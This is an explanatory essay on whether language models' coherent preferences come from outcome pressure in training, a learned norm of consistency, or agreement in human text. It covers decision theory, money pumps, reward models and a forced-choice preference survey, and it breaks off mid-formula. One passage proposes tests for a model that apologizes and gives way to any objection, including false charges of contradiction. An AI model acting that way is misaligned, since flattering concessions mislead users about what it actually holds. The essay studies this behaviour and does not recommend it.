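# Do language models learn coherence as a norm from human text?

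## Coherent preferences and how language models are trained

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting, word by word, a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When asked whether it would rather save a forest or build a hospital, a model will usually choose one. Since 2025, researchers who put many such questions to models have reported that the choices of more capable models are more consistent with one another than those of weaker models. This consistency among an agent's preferences, or among its beliefs, is called coherence. Economists and philosophers have long treated coherence as a requirement of rationality, and some AI safety researchers see it as a sign that a system is starting to pursue goals. A language model could also be coherent for more ordinary reasons. Distinguishing between these explanations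 requires a little decision theory and some knowledge of how developers build these models.

### Preferences, utilities and gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Someone who thinks $10 is good to have doesn't have a preference in this sense until they compare it with something else, such as by choosing it over $5.

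An agent's preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. With ten options, this requires a judgment on each of 45 pairs. Indifference is different from having no view, and a small bonus can help tell them apart. A person who is indifferent between two $10 notes will take whichever one comes with an extra cent. A person who cannot choose between a career in law and a career in music may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds a dollar to its offer. That person neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them, so their preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a harder example, a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational person need not rank these. The usual weaker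 requirement is that a rational agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking any other rule.

The other main rule is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Someone who takes $30 over $20, and $20 over $10, should take $30 over $10. A violation is called a preference cycle, and ordinary tastes can produce one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes and so, to cut down, prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because of a sweet tooth. Cycles can also arise by chance. An agent that chose between each pair of three options by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are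 cycles. It would avoid a cycle the other three quarters of the time, so a single triple without one is weak evidence that an agent's preferences are coherent.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. For any finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Saying that an agent "has a utility function" in this sense therefore means only that its preferences are coherent.

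Numbers that record only the order of preferences are not enough to compare gambles. Suppose one coin toss yields an option numbered 2 or 4, and another yields an option numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first toss. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second toss's average to 5, which favours the second toss. Comparing gambles requires numbers that also record how far apart the options are, and the standard way to get them is to ask about gambles. For example, suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For this lottery it is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok also has a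 utility of 0.75. A lottery with even chances of Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5, so we can predict that the traveller will choose Bangkok over it.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for ranking gambles by this average. They began with completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles, and added two conditions. Continuity requires that whenever an agent ranks Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, the agent finds some lottery over those two exactly as good as Bangkok. Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when comparing them. They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

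People readily violate independence. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery of 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing, so no utility function fits both answers. Many decision theorists are unwilling to call these people irrational.

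The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem that identifies which patterns of preference can be described as maximizing expected utility. An agent can fit this description without calculating anything. The theorem doesn't involve trades, losses or exploitation, so the claim that incoherent agents end up worse off rests on separate arguments with their own assumptions.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

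Suppose an agent prefers a mug to a pen, a pen to a candle, and a candle to a mug, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with the mug, and a dealer offers it three swaps.

| Offer | The agent hands over | The agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | mug and $1 | candle | $1 |
| Second | candle and $1 | pen | $2 |
| Third | pen and $1 | mug | $3 |

The agent welcomed every trade, but it now has the mug it started with and three dollars less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. In the original example, which Gustafsson traces to a 1955 paper, a newly hired professor slips the dean $20 for each switch between three job contracts and ends up back at the first contract, $60 poorer.

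The pump works only if the agent will pay for every swap, however much it has already paid, and considers one trade at a time. An agent that knew the whole series in advance could predict that it would pay to get the mug back once it held the pen. Accepting the pen would then mean finishing with the mug and $3 less, and the agent would rather keep the candle. So it would stop after the first trade, having paid $1 for something it prefers to what it had. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the simple pump but constructs other series of offers meant to exploit agents that plan ahead.

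A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee an agent a loss, even though each is fair by the agent's own probabilities. It exploits incoherent beliefs the way a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. For example, an agent might give a probability of 0.6 both to rain tomorrow and to no rain, numbers that come from an exercise in the decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then worth 60 cents to the agent, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. The agent buys both for $1.20, but exactly one will pay, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

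Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, called beliefs incoherent when they are open to a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that beliefs that violate the axioms of probability always allow one, and beliefs that obey them never do, given suitable limits on which bets count. The entry cautions that an agent with incoherent beliefs need not lose money, since it may never meet a clever bookmaker or may decline to bet, and a confused bookmaker could just as well offer it a sure gain.

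Exposure to loss makes an agent coherent only if other conditions also hold. Katja Grace lists them in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which uses "coherent" to mean satisfying all the axioms of expected utility. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, which may lie in a relation among many preferences at once. The likely loss must be big enough to bother with. The agent must also be able to change its own preferences, and the loss must move it to do so. That last condition can fail, since an agent could look back over the three trades, note that it liked each of them, and conclude that the money was well spent. Whoever has power over the agent can also put pressure on it, and for a language model that is first of all its developer.

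### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) processes an enormous quantity of text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and training adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later training, describes it this way: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Given the question about the forest and the hospital, a base model may add a third option or continue the text as if it were a magazine quiz. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that base models reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. If a base model does pick the hospital, that choice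 reflects what tends to come next in similar text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, people or another language model compare pairs of the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. These preferences belong to the raters, and whether the model develops coherent preferences of its own is a separate question. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second network on thousands of these comparisons to predict what people will prefer, then trains the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead uses a program to check the model's work, such as whether a calculation is correct or software passes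 its tests. These methods train the model to imitate good responses, win approval and get correct results, and any of these pressures might affect how well its preferences fit together.

Some developers publish the model as it stood after each step, so that outsiders can see what each step changed. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of post-training, follows three such models, and the order of the steps differs among them. *Olmo 3* (2025) may be the most useful for separating the pressures. It is an open model family whose developers trained several variants from one base model. The "Think" variant is for explicit reasoning and "Instruct" is for conversation. A third, "RL-Zero", went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations of how an assistant answers.

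In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. Users once got this by asking for it in the prompt, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to produce a chain of thought unasked. The model can then detect a conflict between the answer it is about to give and a principle it has just written down, but not a conflict with an answer it gave in another conversation. If researchers ask each survey question in a fresh conversation and the answers still agree with one another, the agreement has to come from something the model learned in training.

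### What a model says and what it does

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which show in what they do. A shopper may say she would pay a dollar more for fair-trade coffee and then buy a cheaper one. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models. They defined a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences as its decisions in concrete scenarios. For instance, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told the model that it controlled a trolley heading for five people.

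A model may well infer, though, that there is no trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object on this ground that the second question is as hypothetical as the first. In their experiments on 20 models, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do it. For example, a model that picks the longer of two lists to alphabetize has to alphabetize that list. The stake is modest, but the choice determines what the model spends the rest of its reply on. They use "preference coherence" in a narrow sense, measuring only how often three options drawn at random form a cycle. This tests transitivity but not completeness.

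Such studies tend not to test completeness because of how researchers put the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a preference is just a disposition to choose, then an agent that must choose automatically has complete preferences. A forced-choice prompt, which requires a model to name one of two options, has this effect. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this format hides. It asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, and allowed two further answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Depending on the model, these two answers made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of replies. "Equal Preference" is compatible with completeness, since indifference is one way to rank two options. The "Depends" replies are harder to reconcile with it, although a model may give them only because the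 question left out facts that any sensible person would ask for.

The answer format also changes how closely a model's stated values appear to match its decisions. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values twice, once from its abstract comparisons and once from its decisions in moral dilemmas. They then computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose a side in both settings. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally and the researchers excluded those neutral answers. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few firm choices remained to rank the values. Part of any gap between a model's stated values and its decisions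 may therefore come from the answer options it is given.

A model's answers could be coherent because training rewarded results, because the model learned a standard of consistency from human writers, or simply because those writers widely agree about which things are better than others. If a model's answers are coherent, what is the cause, and would the model keep them coherent after thinking about it?

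## Three explanations of coherence and what each predicts

Suppose a model picks a hospital over a forest, a forest over a museum, and a hospital over a museum, each in a fresh conversation. On the outcome-driven explanation, these answers are coherent because training selected behaviour that achieves outcomes, and incoherent behaviour achieved them less well. On the learned-norm explanation, they are coherent because human writers treat consistency as an obligation, and the model has adopted that standard. On the by-product explanation, most writers rank hospitals above forests and forests above museums, so a model that repeats common opinion will look coherent without any outcome pressure or standard of consistency. More than one of these explanations could be true. A single set of survey answers can't distinguish them, but because their mechanisms differ, they should predict different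 results when researchers change the model, the topic or the stakes.

### How outcomes could push an agent towards coherence

The outcome-driven explanation comes from an older argument about AI in general. According to that argument, an agent does best by its own standards if it maximizes expected utility, so advanced AI systems will tend to do this. They will therefore be goal-directed, meaning that they will consistently act to make certain outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If coherence is compatible with every behaviour, it seems we can't use it to predict what an AI system will do.

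Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, so an observer who invents a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour hasn't shown that the agent is coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the program really wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though the same purchases would be coherent for a program that wanted exactly that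 sequence.

Grace describes three routes by which such waste could lead to change. The agent may notice the problem and revise its preferences, the agent may be corrected by its makers or the process that selects it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. She expects the change to be modest. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for some elaborate sequence of trades. It will want roughly what it wanted before but waste less in getting it, which will make it more goal-directed.

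She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people still give incoherent answers to Allais's lotteries after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that it isn't obvious the argument applies at all to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, which is a serious doubt in the case of language models.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, attacks the premise, shared by Grace and many others, that an agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy if it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley finds that none of the theorems people usually cite for this premise implies it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses, and Dutch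 book arguments restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

That leaves money pumps, and the one for completeness is easy to escape. The person who can't choose between law and music, even after the law firm adds a dollar to its offer, might swap the law offer with the extra dollar for the music offer, since she prefers neither. She might then swap music for the law offer without the dollar, for the same reason, and end up a dollar worse off than when she started. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that you rank below one you have already turned down. Under this policy she can take the music offer, but then she keeps it. She sacrifices nothing she prefers by keeping it, because she doesn't prefer law without the dollar to music.

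Thornley proves that the policy can never force an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and reason backwards from them. The policy could do so only if every option still on offer ranked below the one the agent gave up. An agent with foresight would have foreseen this and kept what it had.

Gustafsson has a stronger money-pump argument for completeness, but it relies on the principle that options no longer available don't affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley replies that the argument about AI concerns what advanced systems will do, and that a system may well remember what it turned down if doing so benefits it. Some readers of his post thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. One asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Today's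 assistants may be a modest example, since many answer "Depends" when a survey offers that option.

If Thornley is right, pressure from outcomes favours avoiding dominated choices, and an agent can avoid them while leaving many options unranked. The outcome-driven explanation could then account for a lack of cyclic preferences, but not for completeness. If a model ranks every pair of options in a survey, the forced-choice format is a more likely reason.

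### Where in training would a cycle cost anything?

Training can select against incoherence only if incoherent behaviour scores worse at some stage. Pretraining doesn't penalise incoherence, because it rewards only accurate prediction. If a text contains a preference cycle, the model scores better by predicting the cycle than by correcting it. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates demonstrations.

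In preference tuning, a rater compares two answers to one prompt, so they don't see that the model chose the hospital over the forest on Monday, the forest over the museum on Tuesday and the museum over the hospital on Wednesday. If each answer sounds reasonable on its own, the model gets no penalty for the cycle.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is more promising for the outcome-driven explanation, particularly when a task takes many steps. A model writing software might replace one library with a second, the second with a third, and the third with the first. It would have used up much of its time, and might have no working code when its work is checked. Training would discourage this wavering. But the model would be learning to choose consistently among means within one task, where it can see its earlier steps. That learning would have to generalize a long way to affect separate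 answers about forests and hospitals.

Developers could also penalize incoherence directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models, which would penalize incoherent probabilities. A similar objective built on money pumps would penalize incoherent preferences. Without such an objective, the outcome-driven explanation depends either on models generalizing what they learn from long tasks, or on developers noticing contradictions and training models to avoid them.

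### A reward model cannot represent a cycle

Post-training could also favour transitivity in a way that has little to do with outcomes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model, which is the network that predicts raters' preferences, gives each answer a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

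exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

With rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the answer with the higher reward has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer is always the more likely choice, so these preferences can't form a cycle in which A is favoured over B, B over C, and C over A.

Raters' preferences, taken together, can form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use an old example from voting theory, in which three equal groups of raters rank three answers.

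| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are transitive. For example, two thirds of the raters may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No reward model can match these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, a reward model can capture the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. With three answers, about 6 per cent of the possible mixes of opinion produce a cycle. If at least three raters draw their rankings at random, within certain limits, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows.

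A single rater's preferences can also form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to the rater using different criteria for different comparisons, like the coffee drinker who compared neighbouring cups by health and distant ones by taste.

According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), practitioners fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not the data contain cycles. In the example above, the fitted model gives all three answers the same reward because the data are symmetric across them, so the cycle becomes a tie. The paper also notes that a transitive score needn't reflect anyone's considered judgment. If raters favour concise answers or familiar formats by habit, the reward model can learn that habit.

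More elaborate reward models usually don't help because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes, they still combine everything into one score to make a decision. Models that compare answers in pairs can represent cycles, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

Training on a reward model therefore sends a transitive signal even when the raters' preferences were cyclic. But Liu and colleagues' theorem rules out cycles only among answers to the same prompt. Surveys test for cycles among choices spread over many prompts, so the theorem isn't enough to explain coherent survey answers. A reward model scores an answer given a prompt. "Hospital or forest?", "forest or museum?" and "museum or hospital?" are three prompts with two possible answers each, so the reward model assigns six separate scores. It can score the hospital higher in the first prompt,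 the forest higher in the second and the museum higher in the third, which makes a cycle.

The signal would carry over only if the reward model had learned to score hospitals and forests roughly the same way wherever they appear. A network trained on thousands of comparisons might well do this, because it is a simple way to fit them. This would still differ from the outcome-driven explanation, because the transitivity would come from the format of the score and cyclic behaviour would never have led to a worse result.

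### A standard of consistency in human text

On the learned-norm explanation, a model's coherence comes from human text, which is full of reactions to inconsistency. For example, an opponent reads out what a politician said last year, or a referee rejects a paper because its third section contradicts its first. To predict such text, a model has to learn which pairs of statements draw an objection, and whether the person who made them is likely to retract one, draw a distinction or change the subject. Post-training then gets the model to write as a knowledgeable and careful assistant, and careful characters in human text mostly keep their statements consistent with one another.

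The most developed theory along these lines, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), is about people. It supposes that people act much as language models write, by completing patterns. A person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this. The theory defines behaviour as normative when a widespread convention of approval and disapproval encourages it. On this view, listing one's options, estimating their consequences and choosing the option with the highest expected value is one learned script among many. Economists and engineers teach and enforce it. An economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility can expect a rejection, and a manager who decides without a defensible cost-benefit analysis may suffer professionally.

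Leibo and colleagues assume the resemblance between people and language models, so their theory can't be evidence for it. The theory is more useful for what it implies about a learned norm of rationality, mainly that such a norm would depend on context. They point out that people who fail to apply a rule of logic in an abstract laboratory puzzle commonly use the same rule in an argument. A model that learned coherence this way might apply the norm more strictly in an economics seminar than in a love letter.

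"Learning a norm" can mean several things, as driving in Britain shows. A tourist who keeps left only because the car in front does is conforming to a pattern. A resident who drifts over the centre line, notices, and steers back accepts a standard, because she uses it to correct herself and to criticize other drivers. A visitor who has never heard of the rule and drives on the right is still subject to the standard, and the police can stop him for breaking it.

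Leibo and colleagues draw a distinction that doesn't match the division between the first two of these. Explicit norms are rules that people can put into words and reason with, so people can accept them in the resident's sense. Implicit norms are habits that repetition has built into the network. In their account, more repetition can change these habits, but sound arguments affect them no more than bad ones do. A model with only an implicit norm of consistency would be closer to the tourist. It would give consistent answers as long as the situation resembled those in which people are consistent, and it might not detect when its answers stopped being consistent.

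The learned-norm explanation is distinctive only if the model uses consistency as a standard at least some of the time. Such a model should be able to find and repair a conflict among its own answers without being asked. The by-product explanation requires only that the model reproduce a pattern of opinions about hospitals and forests, and the model needn't have learned anything about consistency itself.

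### Are language models subject to coherence norms?

Whether a model is subject to a standard of coherence, as the visitor is subject to the traffic rules, is a philosophical question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) addresses it for beliefs and leaves desires for later. The paper uses "coherence" for logical consistency among beliefs and for degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability. It calls something irrational if it falls short of a standard that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such standard applies, as with a toaster.

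Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model's internal states represent the world, but they conclude that a base model generally has no beliefs. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not for every representation. For example, it is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. A base model's internal states have a different standard from belief because training shapes them only to predict text. The model might contain an accurate picture of the world, but a simpler, false picture would be just as good if it predicted the text equally well.

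We also shouldn't require a base model to be consistent. It is only supposed to learn its training text faithfully, which includes reflecting the text's contradictions, so requiring consistency would conflict with that purpose. Human beliefs, by contrast, are supposed to match the world, which contains no contradictions even though our evidence about it often conflicts.

Training for truthfulness can change this. If raters reward true answers, and training selects internal states because they contribute to those answers, truth becomes part of what the states are for, and they can count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model that holds them fails by a standard that now applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues think developers could get the same result by connecting a model to the world through a camera, or by training it on text they chose because it was true, but not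 on text that merely happened to be true.

They extend the argument to degrees of belief. To measure these, they propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the total probability it gives to every form of assent by the total for assent and dissent together. If a model puts 0.45 on "yes" and its variants, 0.15 on "no" and its variants, and the rest on evasions, its degree of belief is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75.

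Hofweber and colleagues argue that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability for reasons of accuracy rather than money. The agent in the Dutch book example gives a probability of 0.6 both to rain and to no rain. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each degree of belief and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and adding the results. The agent scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Someone who gave 0.5 to each would score 0.50 either way, and so be more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent degrees of belief, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever happens. An agent that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even if it never bets.

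Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in their argument, which is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Another is that something can fail to meet a standard of correctness without being irrational, as a broken thermometer does when it gives a false reading. They can answer that a thermometer has no beliefs and that a model trained for truthfulness might. Their conclusion then depends heavily on the assumption, which they grant for the sake of argument, that the model's internal states represent the world in the right way.

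Their account also makes inconsistent answers hard to interpret. A model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness has to meet two conflicting requirements. If it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational, or it may have learned its training text faithfully. Researchers can't tell which by studying ordinary models, because the training text is known to be inconsistent, and checking a very large body of text for consistency is computationally intractable. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on synthetic text whose consistency the researchers control. If the text contained no contradictions, any contradiction in the model's beliefs would be a failure of rationality.

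They report that in a companion experiment of this kind, a model's probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence in its training text. They think this largely supports the idea that rational norms have an effect. But a model that had only learned its text faithfully would produce the same result, so the finding doesn't yet distinguish between the two explanations.

Consistent answers are ambiguous in the same way. A model's preferences may fit together because it follows a norm of coherence or, as the by-product explanation holds, because it accurately learned text that was already consistent.

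### Does the argument carry over to preferences?

Hofweber and colleagues' argument for consistency assumes that all beliefs are made true or false by the same world. But there may be no fact that makes it correct to prefer the hospital to the forest. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can truthfully report all three preferences. Training for truthfulness would then encourage the model to report this cycle, but would not remove the cycle.

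Claims about value are different because, if "better than" is transitive, as people ordinarily assume, then "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" can't all be true. If such claims can be true or false, a model trained for truthfulness would be subject to a norm against asserting all three. Its choices might also become transitive if they followed its value judgments. An easy test is to ask models the same questions in two wordings. If a norm of truth explains models' coherence, they should produce fewer cycles when asked which option is better than when asked which they prefer.

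If usefulness replaces truth as the standard of correctness for preferences, the result is a version of the outcome-driven explanation. Developers train assistants to serve their users' aims, and an assistant with cyclic preferences over flights could spend a user's money on changes that lead back to the original booking. Its preferences would be incorrect by this standard because cycles lead to bad results.

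Of the coherence requirements, completeness carries over least well. Consistency doesn't require an opinion on every question, and a truthful model with no view about forests and hospitals should say so. So neither truthfulness nor avoiding dominated choices gives a model much reason to rank everything. Whether an agent has a reason to be coherent for its own sake is a separate question.

### Agreement that is already in the text

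The by-product explanation is that a model learns roughly how good or bad people think each thing is, because this helps it predict what they write. When forced to choose between two things, the model compares its estimates for them. If the estimates behave like numbers on a single scale, the choices will be transitive, and larger models will produce fewer cycles because their estimates are more precise.

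A model can look to an observer as if it had learned transitivity as a norm just by usually picking the more popular option. Suppose it picks that option in each pair 95 per cent of the time, and its three answers are independent. It will produce a cycle in just under 5 per cent of triples, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses.

Cases where rankings disagree are more revealing. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a model that spreads its probability over several transitive rankings of three options.

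| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.4 |
| B over C over A | 0.2 |
| C over A over B | 0.2 |
| C over B over A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It also gives a probability of 0.6 to B over C and to C over A. If it always outputs the most probable answer, its choices will form a cycle and it can be money-pumped. The arithmetic is the same as for the three groups of raters, with strands of opinion in the text in place of the groups.

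Goldstein's conclusion that next-word predictors can never be fully coherent, however large, seems too strong. If a model gives one ranking more than half the probability, its most probable answers all follow that ranking and there is no cycle. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain, because varied text rewards varied predictions and training discourages extreme ones. This is a good reason to expect cycles in base models. But post-training also optimizes for approval, and Liu and colleagues observe that enough reinforcement learning against a reward model can concentrate nearly all the probability on one response.

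Some disagreement among writers also leaves a model's preferences coherent if the model outputs its most probable answer. If 60 per cent of writers rank A over B over C and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse, the model gives the majority's answer for every pair. A model that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities would still produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, about 24 per cent of the time. So on contested topics, how researchers draw answers from the model can matter as much as what it learned.

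Goldstein's argument applies to answers given in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so once it has chosen A over B and B over C, the natural continuation is to choose A over C. Goldstein suggests that each conversation may create a separate agent whose preferences depend on the first few answers. A learned norm of consistency would also have much of its effect within a single conversation.

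### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions is the most direct test, but an increase in coherence alone would fit all three explanations. Post-training might reward better outcomes, make the model write as a more careful speaker, or just make it state common opinions more firmly. It is more useful to know which training step causes the increase and whether the base model was already coherent on topics where people agree.

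Telling a model that it has contradicted itself is a simple test, but the model's response is easy to misread. Human text contains many apologies, and raters tend to like them, so a model may give way to any objection. Researchers can check for this by sometimes pointing to a contradiction that isn't there. A model that has learned consistency as a norm should reject the false claim. When the contradiction is real, the model should change its other answers to match the correction, including answers that nobody has questioned.

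Prompting the model to adopt a different persona helps separate its preferences from those of the character it usually plays. If coherence comes from a learned norm, the model should be more coherent when playing a logician than when playing a scatterbrain, even if the two characters have similar tastes. If coherence comes from agreement in text, it should depend on how much people of each kind agree with one another.

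| Test | Outcome-driven | Learned-norm | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and post-trained models | Coherence rises mainly with reinforcement learning on results, most of all on long tasks | A base model is already more coherent when its prompt sets up a careful speaker; post-training makes that speaker the default | A base model is already coherent where text agrees; post-training mostly makes its answers firmer |
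| Topics on which text disagrees | Little loss of coherence if the options mattered to results in training | The model settles on a view and keeps to it, at least where it can see its earlier answers | More cycles and more nearly even choices |
| Situations where inconsistency costs something | Coherence rises with the cost | Coherence rises when the setting calls for justification, whatever the cost | No change |
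| A change of persona | Coherence survives in any persona that pursues results | Coherence varies with how careful the character is | The ranking shifts to what such people tend to write, and is coherent where they agree |
| A contradiction pointed out | The model revises its answer if the contradiction would cost it something | The model revises related answers too, and rejects false charges | The model may apologize, but its other answers stay as they were |

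## Forced-choice surveys of model preferences

Much of the belief that language models become more coherent as they become more capable rests on one large survey. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots thousands of forced choices between possible events and found that, for the best models, a single utility function predicted most of the answers. They concluded that value systems have emerged in AI. AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the survey's researchers work, presents the result as a challenge to the view that models merely reflect biases in their training data. The survey provides good evidence that the answers are coherent, but its evidence about the source of that coherence mostly points to the training data.

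### How the survey worked

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Others concern the respondent, who might receive a kayak, become a fry cook at McDonald's or spend an hour writing an essay on Hume. A few are about AI, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems.

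Mazeika and colleagues put pairs of these outcomes to 18 models that anyone can download and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They presented the two options as observations about the state of the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". All the models they list are chat models, so the survey can't show whether the base models were coherent too.

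Models sometimes favour a letter regardless of which outcome it stands for. To cancel this out, the researchers sampled 20 independent answers for each pair, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. If it chose the kayak 18 times, they recorded a 90 per cent preference for the kayak.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about each one 20 times, so the researchers used 8,965, or about 7 per cent. An algorithm began with a random selection, estimated the utilities, and then repeatedly looked for pairs that seemed close in utility and whose members it had seldom compared. A choice between close outcomes, such as a kayak and a horse, may help to place both, whereas a choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike adds little information.

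### Turning choices into utilities

A utility function in the strict sense allows no exceptions, but a model that chooses the kayak 18 times out of 20 has made two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and its utility on any occasion is a draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The agent chooses whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

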